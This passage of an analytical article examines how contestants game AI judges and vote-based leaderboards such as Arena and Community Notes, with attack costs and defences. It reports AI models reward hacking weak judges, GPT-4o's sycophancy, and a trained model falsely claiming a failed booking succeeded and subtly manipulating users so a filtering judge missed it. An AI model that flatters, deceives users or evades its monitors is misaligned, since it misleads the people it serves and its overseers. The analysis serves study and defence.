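The smaller contestant faced Qwen2.5-3B, which had a lead of 2.40. The larger one faced Qwen2.5-7B, a better judge whose lead was only 1.49 because its contestant was also better. Despite the first judge's larger lead, h reached 0.3 after 17 steps for that judge and 45 for the second. If the lead determined how long a judge lasted, the first should have lasted at least as long as the second. h reached 0.5 after 26 and 90 steps, but that comparison is less reliable because h for the second judge levelled off just below 0.5. Another pair of combinations, also chosen in advance, differed in the same direction.

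This weakly favours the judge's own ability as the explanation. With only 12 combinations, Wang couldn't statistically separate the effect of ability from that of the lead, for either the pace or the final h. Each combination had two to four runs, all on one type of question. Claude Opus 5.5 did all the computing and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results.

The study also provides little evidence about judges weaker than their contestants, a situation a platform would reach if it kept the same scorer for years. Wang cites a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues that found the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the contestant. Only one judge in Wang's experiments was smaller than its contestant, and it was about as good at maths and came from a different model family.

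These judges also did not reason before giving a verdict. According to Wang, other work from 2026 found that judges without reasoning are easy to exploit on open-ended tasks. Contestants trained against reasoning judges did well with a separate, trusted judge, but partly because their answers exploited judges in general.

### Training against a different scorer

A platform can keep its scorer private, but a contestant could train against a similar one and hope that the same errors work on both. In Zhou's study, other judges also accepted wrong answers that Qwen3-4B had learned to give. Applying the formula for h to the published acceptance rates gives 0.65 for Gemma-3-12B, 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B. Even when three judges had to agree, they still accepted over half of the wrong answers.

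Wang found less transfer. Errors learned from the smallest Qwen2.5 judge had almost no extra success with Llama-3.2-3B, and those learned from the two larger judges gave an h between 0.07 and 0.36. The two studies' figures aren't strictly comparable, because Wang looked only at errors that had already fooled the first judge, but in both studies Llama judges were relatively resistant to errors learned from Qwen judges. Keeping the scorer private probably gives some protection, depending on how closely it resembles the public ones.

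### Gains that voters confirmed

Optimising for an AI scorer can also produce something people like. On 2 October 2026, Arena reported that it had trained image models with two rewards. One came from a reward model trained on 5 million Arena votes, and the other from rubrics, which list explicit criteria for an image. FLUX.2-dev, an image model from Black Forest Labs, rose to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard, where people vote.

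This was probably a large improvement. On Arena's (2026) text-to-image leaderboard for 5 June, the second-placed model had 1,273 points and the twelfth had 1,175. None of the top twelve came from Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX.2-dev, so against the same field FLUX.2-dev would have needed to gain at least about 100 points to reach second place. This estimate is rough because new models join all the time.

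Arena also says the method moved Ideogram 4 past every publicly listed open-source model. That is less impressive, because Ideogram 4 already ranked highly among them in June. The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution* reported that it ranked first among open-weight models on another leaderboard, Design Arena, and ninth overall in the text-to-image arena. It was the only open model in Arena's top twelve.

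### Why the results differ

The first difference is that Arena's reward model had learned what people prefer from millions of votes, while the judges in the two maths studies were general language models with no training for the task. The votes that measured the improvement also came from the same site as the training votes, so the reward and the final test measured almost the same thing. People elsewhere might like the new images less.

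The tests also measured different things, as Arena counted votes while the maths studies counted correct answers. If people had voted on the maths solutions without checking the sums, they might well have preferred the more convincing errors too. Images are easier for voters to judge because many of their flaws are visible, such as a missing object or a distorted hand.

The rubrics may have helped by penalising errors that the reward model's score didn't reflect. If voters tend to like dramatic lighting, a model trained only on their preferences might learn to add it even when the request was for three red cups on a plain table. A rubric covering the number of cups, their colour and the plain table would lower the score if any of these were wrong. The leaderboard result alone can't show how much of the gain came from the rubrics and how much from the votes.

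*Strong Reward Only*, a study of image models, found that training on several reward models doesn't in itself prevent reward hacking, and that success depends on how reliable those models are. A second reward is most useful if it tends to be right where the first is wrong. The judges in Zhou's study often accepted the same wrong answers, so adding more judges helped little.

Voters may also miss some of the damage caused by optimising for the scorer. According to *MIRO*, training an image model on a single reward makes its images less varied and less faithful to the request. A voter who sees one image from each model can notice that a requested cup is missing, but not that the model now gives every picture the same style. The model could therefore rise on the leaderboard while its images become more alike.

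The remaining difference is how strongly the training optimises for the score. Researchers often measure this by how far the trained model has moved from the original, using the KL divergence. This is the average of ln(p_new / p_old) over the trained model's answers, where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to the same answer. In Wang's first pair of combinations, h reached 0.3 at a divergence of 5 to 7 for the weaker judge and at more than twice that, about 14 to 16, for the stronger one.

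With a weak scorer, very little pushing is enough. Choosing the best of N answers also counts as optimisation, and its divergence is at most:

ln N − (N − 1)/N

In Zhou's programming test, the 1.7B judge accepted about 47% of single attempts, and 27% worked. When the judge picked the best of 16 attempts, it accepted about 88% of its picks, but only 29% worked. Selecting by the judge's score barely improved the success rate, so choosing from fewer attempts wouldn't have helped.

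Optimising for a reward model trained on human preferences helps more at first. Wang contrasts the maths results with the pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton described in 2023, in which optimising for a reward model first improves the answers and later makes them worse. A developer who stops in time can keep the improvement. The reward keeps rising after quality begins to fall, so to know when to stop, the developer needs a measure that the training doesn't reward, such as an answer key or fresh votes.

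## What happens when contestants target the votes?

Fresh votes can show that a contestant has over-optimised for an AI scorer, but only if the contestant hasn't also influenced the votes. It might influence them by casting false votes, by entering the ranking many times and publishing only its best result, or by producing answers that voters like but that don't serve them. Only false votes are plainly fraud, because Arena's rules allow developers to test several versions of a model, and any ranking by votes rewards developers for pleasing voters.

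### False votes

An Arena voter who wants to promote a model has to know which answer it wrote. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. According to its *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible don't count towards the ranking. Arena also discards votes if an answer reveals its model's name.

But a model's choice of words can identify it too. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to tell one model's answers from those of others. With suitable prompts, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time for most of the 22 models tested.

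The researchers then simulated an attack on an offline copy of the leaderboard, using 1.7 million real votes. The attacker voted for the target model whenever it seemed present and otherwise abstained. They assumed that the attacker recognised the target with 95% accuracy and that no defences limited the number of votes.

| Target's starting place | Place reached | False votes | Battles the attacker had to start |
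|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th | 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th | 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th | 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many battles because Arena chooses the models, and any one model appeared in only about 1.5% of battles. The true number of votes may also be higher than the table shows, because the published counts seem to leave out votes cast when the attacker wrongly thinks the target is present. With a 5% false alarm rate, this would happen in about 5% of the battles without the target, roughly three times as often as the target really appeared.

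An attacker can avoid this waste by also voting on battles between other models. If model A is just behind model B, a vote for model C over B lowers B's rating and can move A into B's place. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, using about 1.7 million votes on 129 models, and found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. In one simulation, rigging raised Phi-3-small 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it only one.

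Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so their figure of hundreds of votes should be compared with the tens of thousands of battles in the table, not with the 322 or 696 false votes. The saving in battles depends on the attacker recognising every model instead of just one. The test most favourable to the attacker provided the models' real names and assumed that nobody else was voting. Min and colleagues also considered attackers who had to guess the names, could see only the public ratings and competed with other people's votes.

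The cost of moving a model depends largely on how many votes it already has. For a model that wins about half its battles, a rough formula is:

false wins needed ≈ (existing votes) × (rating points to gain) × ln(10) / 800

In November 2026, the second-placed model on Arena's text leaderboard had 27,193 votes and was 7 points behind the leader, which had 4,262 votes. By this formula, the second-placed model would have needed about 550 false wins to catch up. A model with as few votes as the leader could gain 7 points with fewer than 100 false wins. New models are therefore the easiest to promote with false votes, and Arena also shows them more often.

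An attack needs even fewer votes when models have similar ratings. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used a smaller set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and added up to 10,000 strategic votes for each target. With their strongest method, 23 models rose more than ten places, and the largest gain was 20. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. The easiest models to move were those just below a cluster of slightly higher-rated models. The top ten on Arena's November text leaderboard were such a cluster, with only 26 points between first and tenth.

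Fleisig and colleagues also found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. The full text leaderboard has more than 9 million votes, so if the same gain required 2% of them, that would be about 180,000 votes. But this applies to votes spread over random pairs, and fewer would be needed if they were concentrated on the target and its closest rivals.

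Careless votes can also distort rankings. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that this happened when 10% of votes were careless or hostile. As with an AI scorer's errors, random votes mostly shrink the gaps between models, while a shared habit can change their order. If 10% of voters always choose the longer answer, a model with a true win rate of 48% that always writes more than its rival would record a win rate of 53% and take the lead. Even fewer votes can change a close ranking. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to replace the leader.

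None of these researchers attacked the live site, so their results show what false votes would do if Arena counted them, but not how many would get past its checks. Huang and colleagues estimated that attacking an undefended site would cost about $440, mostly for building the classifier. Arena already had bot detection at the time and was adding more protection. Arena told them it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, which is somewhat reassuring, although a careful attacker would try to vote like everyone else and might go unnoticed.

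A supporter can also help a model with honest votes, by choosing prompts that suit it. When Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 battles in Hungarian, Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th. This probably overstates the effect of real prompts. The researchers picked each model's best language from about 40, and a model could have as few as 20 battles in a language. With 20 battles, the margin of error on a win rate is about 22 percentage points. The team then added copies of the recorded battles instead of collecting new votes, so any lucky wins in Hungarian would have been copied too.

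### Selective entry

A developer can similarly exploit luck by testing several versions of a model and publishing the one with the highest rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had 27 unnamed models on Arena in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. They counted another 16 being tested for the leaderboard of models that understand images. Arena shared the results with developers privately, and only versions that became public appeared on the leaderboard. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

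Suppose a developer tests ten versions that are equally good. All have a true rating of 1,400, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. From lowest to highest, the ten results would on average be:

1,385 – 1,390 – 1,393 – 1,396 – 1,399 – 1,401 – 1,404 – 1,407 – 1,410 – 1,415

The developer publishes the version with 1,415. Every vote was honest and no version is better than another, but the published rating is about 1.5 standard errors too high. In general:

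expected inflation = (standard error) × m(N)

Here m(N) is the average of the largest of N random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Equal versions tested | m(N) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions, so it depends more on the standard error. Singh and colleagues estimate a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures come from a simulation whose spread the researchers chose. It calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

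LMArena's figure is plausible. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the formula gives an inflation of about 14 points for 50 equal versions. Ten equal versions would gain 100 points only if each had about 30 votes. But even 11 points would be enough to change several places near the top of the November leaderboard.

The versions a developer tests usually differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the highest-rated one is real. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 8 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 6. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²), or 10 points, and the best of ten will measure about 15 points above the average version. On average, 64% of that lead (8² / 10²), or about 10 points, reflects voters' real preference for that version, and the other 5 or so points are luck.

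LMArena emphasises the real part, and argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This also helps users if they need what Arena's voters prefer. But developers who can test many versions still have an advantage over those who submit one.

To show the effect on the live site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. LMArena is right that a gap of 17 points is unremarkable. With standard errors of about 11 points, the scores of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But Singh and colleagues are also right, because a developer who could publish the higher score and drop the other would gain from this noise.

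LMArena's better argument is that the inflation fades as new people vote. If a model had an 11-point advantage from 3,000 test votes and then received 27,000 new votes, pooling all 30,000 would shrink the advantage to about 1 point. But the inflation is largest at launch, when a high rank attracts the most attention.

Several other findings concerned how Arena treats different developers. The table sets them beside LMArena's reply and the present rules, from Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026):

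| Finding by Singh and colleagues | LMArena's reply in 2025 | Rules as of 30 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few favoured developers tested many versions under an unstated policy | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed | Any developer may test several versions, with no fixed limit |
| Publishing the best version inflates its score | The effect is small and fades with fresh votes | The score of a model tested before release is preliminary until it has enough fresh votes |
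| OpenAI and Google each received about 20% of the data, and fully open-source models 8.9% in total | Open models made up 40.9%, and the best models appear more often to improve the user experience | Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones may appear more often |
| Arena had quietly retired 205 of 243 models, while its official list had 47 | Arena would mark retired models clearly | A public list records every retired model |

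The figures for open models conflict less than they seem to. Singh and colleagues counted models with published weights (29.7% of the data) separately from fully open-source ones (8.9%). Together, the two groups received 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure of 40.9%.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every test result and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Developers still receive the results privately and may withdraw an unreleased model, so they can still publish only the best of many versions. The preliminary label warns readers about this, but the rules don't define how many fresh votes are enough.

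Developers can also gain without private testing. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that openly entering several copies of a model can help, because each copy is another chance to be lucky. They simulated votes, treating Arena's ratings of 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality, and ranked each model by its best-placed copy. One extra copy moved some models up seven places or more. The gains were largest on leaderboards with few votes per pair, such as the one for coding.

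Hays and colleagues propose having each developer rank its own models in advance. No model can score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks the first higher. If the first scores 1,405 and the second 1,412, the second is reduced to 1,405. If the second scores 1,398, the best score is still 1,405. Either way, the developer does no better than with the first copy alone. The rule can lower a good model's score if its developer ranks it too low, so they also propose a version that applies only where the models' confidence intervals overlap.

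A developer might also gain from extra copies of someone else's model. Suppose A and B have similar ratings, but A beats C 80% of the time and B beats C only 60% of the time. Each additional copy of C adds battles in which A does better than B. For each target model, Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of the model that helped it most. One target rose from 19th place to 4th, although most gains were between one and seven places. Arrow's theorem concerns this kind of dependence on third contestants. In Kiribati, which uses a related points system in some elections, candidates have entered to change how other candidates rank.

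These gains probably overstate the risk on Arena. Each copy had C's recorded results, including any lucky ones, whereas Arena would collect fresh votes on each new model. Ten copies of the same model would also be easy to notice if they gave similar answers.

### Pleasing voters

A developer can raise a model's rank without making it more useful, even by entering only one model and leaving the voting to real users. In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Arena turned out to differ from the one Meta had released. Arena, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), described it as a model customised "to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the released version, which ranked far lower. Anyone who had chosen Llama 4 for its original rank would have downloaded a different model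 from the one Arena had ranked.

Arena now requires developers to confirm in writing that a model with an early public score is identical to the one they intend to release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public version. This ties the ranking to models that people can use, but a developer could comply by releasing the crowd-pleasing version to everyone.

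In 2024, Arena had introduced style control, a partial remedy for crowd-pleasing. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model for the length and formatting of answers, as Arena later did for the advantage of appearing on the left. Suppose A leads B by 20 points on the votes alone, but A's answers are longer by an amount that is usually worth 30 points. With style control, A would be 10 points behind B.

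Style control, like the length correction for LLM judges, assumes that longer answers are no better on average. If a long answer wins because it includes a step that the short one left out, style control takes away some of the credit for that step.

Style control also corrects only for the features it measures. A developer could train a model to be warmer, more flattering or more confident without making its answers longer. The answer about cake pans may have won its vote because it sounded confident, and correcting for length and formatting might not have changed the result.

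Arena shares conversations with developers, who can use them to learn what voters like. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. When the share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited, which suggests that the model adapted to Arena's prompts and voters' tastes more than it improved in general.

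LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with Arena's voters. A gain on Arena's kind of prompts may also be useful in itself, since people do ask those questions. To tell whether a developer has only learned to please voters, someone would have to check qualities that voters tend to miss, such as factual accuracy.

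### Suppressing Community Notes

On Community Notes, a contestant may want to keep a note from appearing, for example because it corrects their own post. Bridging requires approval from both sides, so a note's opponents can block it by withholding their approval.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues tested how many hostile raters this would take. They ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. Because they had assigned each note a true helpfulness score, they could check whether the algorithm published the right ones. They generated the ratings from the algorithm's formula, with some randomness, and matched real data on the mix of ratings and the number of ratings per note and per rater.

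Even when all raters were honest, the algorithm left more than 40% of the truly helpful notes unpublished in most settings. In a smaller test where every rater judged every note, it missed only 1.3%. Missing ratings therefore probably cause many of the errors, although that test also used notes whose helpfulness varied less.

The researchers then added bad raters, who marked down notes they recognised as helpful and rated everything else normally. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the algorithm published no truly helpful notes.

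A small share of raters can keep a note from being published. For example, a note might have a helpfulness score of 0.42 and an average rating of 0.75. If 12% of raters from both sides give it 0 instead, its average falls by 0.09. If the algorithm attributes the whole drop to the note, its score becomes 0.33, below the 0.40 needed for publication.

X filters out such raters by ignoring anyone whose ratings match the final verdict less than two thirds of the time. In the simulation, this filter worked well while bad raters were rare. Once they made up more than about 12% of raters, they changed the verdicts. The notes they had marked down failed, so their ratings looked accurate and the filter stopped removing these raters.

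In another set of simulations, coordinated raters marked down only helpful notes that leaned towards one side. When they made up about 5% of all raters, they began to suppress more of the targeted notes than of the others. At about 20%, they blocked all the targeted notes and left notes from the other side unaffected. When raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from a particular side, a coordinated group of as few as 5% of raters could block 90% of the targeted notes.

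Bad raters hardly increased the share of unhelpful notes that the algorithm published, but helpful notes on the targeted side disappeared, so nearly all the notes published on that side were unhelpful. When 25% of raters were coordinated bad raters, the published notes on that side were on average 55% less helpful than the notes that should have been published.

The percentages are hard to translate into a number of people. X's data from June 2025 include 1.15 million raters, and 5–20% of them would be about 58,000 to 231,000 people. But the average note in the simulation had only 92 ratings, and 12% of those is 11. A group that wanted to block one note could concentrate on it and rate honestly elsewhere, which might also help its members get past the filter. The study spread its bad raters at random across all notes, so it didn't test this.

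The simulation also assumes that bad raters can judge a note's true helpfulness, that everyone's viewpoint fits on a single scale, and that the two sides are equally large. These assumptions may not hold on X. The study applied the algorithm's basic limits on a note's helpfulness and viewpoint scores, but X makes further checks before it publishes a note. The thresholds of 5%, 12% and 20% are therefore better read as signs that a minority could be enough than as estimates for the live system.

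In the simulation, coordinated suppression cut the share of targeted notes that appeared from about 20% to about 1%, while the share for the other side rose slightly. Such a change could reveal an attack on X, but only to someone who knew which notes belonged to which side. Truong and colleagues found that the algorithm's own estimates of a note's viewpoint could be too inaccurate for this. They conclude that detecting such an attack requires a way to classify notes that doesn't depend on the ratings.

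## What openings does the combination itself create?

When a weighted sum combines AI scores with votes, a contestant can make up a loss on one with a gain on the other. The contestant therefore doesn't have to fool both, and can manipulate whichever is easier to move. Other openings arise when the two signals depend on each other, for instance when a platform trains its AI scorer on the votes.

OpenAI has documented one of these openings in a live product, and experiments on model training have reproduced parts of others. The rest are inferences from designs that Arena and X have published, not reports of what contestants have done.

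### The cheaper signal

Suppose a combined rating gives weight w to an AI rating and 1 − w to a vote rating. Raising the AI rating by one point costs a contestant c_A, and raising the vote rating by one point costs c_V. The price of one combined point is then:

cost through the AI = c_A / w

cost through votes = c_V / (1 − w)

Suppose it costs a contestant 1 to raise the AI score by a point and 5 to raise the vote score by a point. If the AI score has a 25% weight, raising the combined score by a point costs 4 through the AI score and about 6.7 through votes. A contestant who only wants rank would therefore spend their whole budget on the AI score. The two routes cost the same when the AI score's weight, w, is c_A / (c_A + c_V), where c_A and c_V are the costs of an AI point and a vote point. In this example, that weight is one sixth.

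| Weight on the AI | Cost through the AI | Cost through votes | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 16.7% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Giving the AI score a small weight makes the ranking harder to climb than one based only on votes. The effort required peaks at a weight of one sixth (about 17%), where it equals the effort of manipulating the AI score plus that of manipulating the votes. Above 20%, the combined ranking is easier to climb than one based only on votes.

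These costs are invented, and a platform would struggle to find out the real ones. Arena scales its factuality outcomes to vary as much as human votes do, but one could still cost more to improve than the other. Costs also rise as a contestant uses up the easy improvements. In the example, the contestant would switch to votes once an AI point cost more than 1.67, so most contestants would probably end up working on both.

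Users benefit if the easiest way to raise a factuality score is to make fewer mistakes. The danger is that the easiest points come from the scorer's errors, as they did when Zhou's maths model learned to write more convincing wrong answers.

Model training can similarly favour the easier signal. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A model with 1.5 billion parameters earned nearly the full reward for length, the easier goal, within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell at first.

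The researchers then lowered the weight on the length reward to try to reduce its influence on a 7-billion-parameter model. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult maths competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. The cost model predicts something like this, because a change in weight matters only if it changes which route is cheaper. The comparison is loose, though, because the length reward, unlike a rating, had a maximum.

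Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With the team's own training method, the model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a self-published account of training models on a few processors, also recommends making other rewards depend on correctness once a model starts exploiting their sum.

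The same experiments showed a problem with adding the signals too early. The usual training method, GRPO, adds up each answer's rewards and then rescales the totals within a group of answers to the same question. If there are two answers and one earns nothing, the other gets a rescaled score of 0.71 whether it earned one reward or both, so the second reward adds nothing. The team's method, GDPO, rescales each reward before adding them, which gives 1.41 for both rewards and 0.71 for one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 29.4% accuracy on AIME with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO.

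A ranking could lose information in the same way if it added the two signals for each battle and recorded only the winner. An answer that won clearly on votes and facts would get the same credit as one that barely won on the total. Arena avoids this because its composite loss keeps the votes and the factuality outcomes separate.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began reversing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this reward and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

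An invented example shows how this can happen without any fault in the primary reward. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points higher on user ratings and 1 point lower on the primary reward. If user ratings have weight w and the primary reward has the rest, flattery changes the total by:

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

Training discourages flattery when w is below one third and encourages it when w is above one third. Above that threshold, the primary reward still penalises flattery by the same amount, but the other signal outweighs the penalty.

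OpenAI's checks before the release combined several signals too. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these results. It released the model and later called that the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check on this change. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably do well in the trial.

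OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the new reward contributed. The company called its explanation an early assessment, said that changes to memory and fresher data may also have contributed, and gave no weights or measurements. The case also concerns the training of one model rather than a public ranking. The account is still good evidence that a signal from users can undo a check that was working, because OpenAI had little reason to report a mistake it hadn't made.

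OpenAI proposed two kinds of remedy. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would keep the weighted sum but change its inputs. The longer account goes further and commits OpenAI to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, no matter how good the results of user trials look.

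### Requiring both signals to approve

A ranking can work the same way by promoting an item only if the AI score and the vote each reach a threshold. To compare this with a weighted sum, take the earlier costs of 1 and 5 and assume that lowering a score costs as much as raising it:

| | Weighted sum, 25% on the AI | Both must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Promote an item that is 10 points short on each signal | 40 | 60 |
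| Block an item that is 10 points above the threshold on each signal | 40 | 10 |

Under joint approval, a contestant has to buy 10 points on each signal, for a total cost of 10 + 50 = 60. The cost would be the same under the best possible weighting, but joint approval achieves this without the platform needing to know the costs. It also makes blocking cheaper, because an opponent has to lower only one signal.

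The last figure probably overstates the danger from opponents. An AI score usually depends on the item itself, so an opponent can't easily lower it and would have to use votes. Blocking an item through votes takes 67 under the weighted sum and 50 under joint approval, a smaller difference. The risk is still serious when approval has to come from two groups of people, as in Community Notes. In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, a minority of hostile raters could suppress helpful notes.

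The scorer can also block good items. Suppose the AI and the voters each reject 10% of good items and accept 20% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both to approve admits only 4% of bad items but rejects 19% of good ones. If they always make the same errors, it admits 20% of bad items, the same as either alone. Joint approval therefore keeps out more bad items only to the extent that the AI and the voters make different errors.

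X's Community Writer similarly uses AI filters to reject weak drafts of its own notes before people rate the rest, so raters can't rescue a good draft that a filter has wrongly rejected.

Requiring approval from both the AI scorer and the voters also rewards behaviour that fools both. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

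The researchers then had an LLM judge remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings. In others, the model learned subtler manipulation, which presumably still pleased the users but was harder for the judge to spot. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than they had before training.

The simulated users were deliberately easy to exploit, so the experiments can't show how often this would happen with real people. But even when only 2% of the users in one setting were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with the others. A platform that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

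### New models and small samples

A new model may be ranked on AI scores alone. AutoEval gives it a provisional rating from a reward model before people have voted, so the AI's weight is effectively 100%. In the cost example, a rating point would then cost 1 instead of 4, though this opening closes as votes arrive.

To use this opening, a developer would need a scorer that resembles Arena's. The developer could train one on the votes Arena has published, then train its model against that scorer. Arena also takes AutoEval's prompts from real battles, so a developer whose older model took part in one of those battles has already received the prompt. These are inferences from the published method.

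Another opening is that Arena fact-checks few battles. By July it had checked only about 1.4% of text battles (130,000 of more than 9 million). Arena notes that when there is less factuality data than vote data, confidence intervals tend to widen as the factuality weight rises.

A model with 4,262 votes, as the November leader had, would have about 60 audited battles if Arena checked every model's battles at that rate. Its margin of error on votes was ±10 points. Since the margin grows as the number of battles shrinks, its factuality rating would have a margin of about ±84. The margin on the combined rating would then be:

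√((0.75 × 10)² + (0.25 × 84)²) ≈ 22 points

Adding the facts would more than double the uncertainty in a model's score. This would help a developer who tests many versions and publishes the one that scores highest. The highest-scoring of ten equally good versions would appear about 17 points too high on average, compared with 8 on votes alone. Arena could avoid this by auditing more battles of new models, and it may already do so.

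### Answers without checkable claims

An answer with no checkable claims can't lose on factuality under Arena's rules. Arena treats this as intended, because it wants the factuality signal to measure only the harm of confident false statements. It expects voters to penalize a model that avoids making claims.

Whether a model can raise its combined score by avoiding checkable claims depends on how much voters dislike such answers. A model that wins half of its battles on votes but only 40% on facts is about 70 points behind its typical opponent on facts. If it stopped making checkable claims, its factuality win rate would rise to at least 50%, adding at least 17.6 points to its combined score if facts have a 25% weight.

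The model would lose this gain if its vote score dropped by 23.5 points, which would happen if its win rate fell from 50% to 46.6%. An evasive model would surely lose more than that, so Arena's reply is convincing for answers that say almost nothing. A model that is already better than average on facts would have no reason to be evasive.

The reply is less convincing for models that avoid only some claims. Arena's checker skips subjective or ambiguous statements, so a model could write that a treatment "works remarkably well" instead of stating how many patients recover. This would keep the confident tone that voters may like and leave the checker nothing to check. This is also an inference from the published rules. Some of these changes would be improvements, because leaving out a figure that the model was likely to get wrong is usually better than inventing one.

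A contestant could also do the opposite and add easy claims. Arena compares the average truth of the claims in each answer, so a mistake counts for less in a longer list. For simplicity, count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. An answer with one mistake among five claims averages 0.80, and adding five obvious truths raises the average to 0.90 without correcting the mistake. With the constant T at 0.05, as in the earlier example, the answer's share of a factuality win against an opponent averaging 0.87 would rise from about 20% to 65%. If voters mistook the extra claims for thoroughness, they would reward them too.

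### When the AI scorer depends on the votes

When one judge is trained on another's verdicts, the two tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The reward model behind AutoEval was trained on Arena's votes. Its high correlation with the live ratings shows that it predicts voters well, but isn't independent evidence that either ranking puts the better model first.

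False votes would change the ratings directly, and if Arena trained the reward model on them, they would also teach it to favour answers like the target's. A few thousand false votes among millions would probably matter little. They could matter more if Arena gives recent votes extra weight in training, which it might do to help the reward model follow changes in taste.

Fleisig and colleagues point out that if a model's supporters choose prompts that suit it, later tests that reuse those prompts will also favour similar models. AutoEval reuses prompts from live battles, so in principle it could inherit this bias.

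A platform could also create false agreement by using an AI scorer to discard careless votes. Suppose 1,000 people choose between A and B:

| | Voter prefers A | Voter prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| AI prefers A | 400 | 200 |
| AI prefers B | 100 | 300 |

A and B tie at 500 votes each, and the AI's choices match 70% of the votes. Suppose the platform discards half of the 300 votes that contradict the AI, removing 100 votes for B and 50 for A. A then leads 450 to 400, or by about 20 rating points, and agreement rises to 82%. The AI's scores have determined the winner even though they have no official weight in the ranking.

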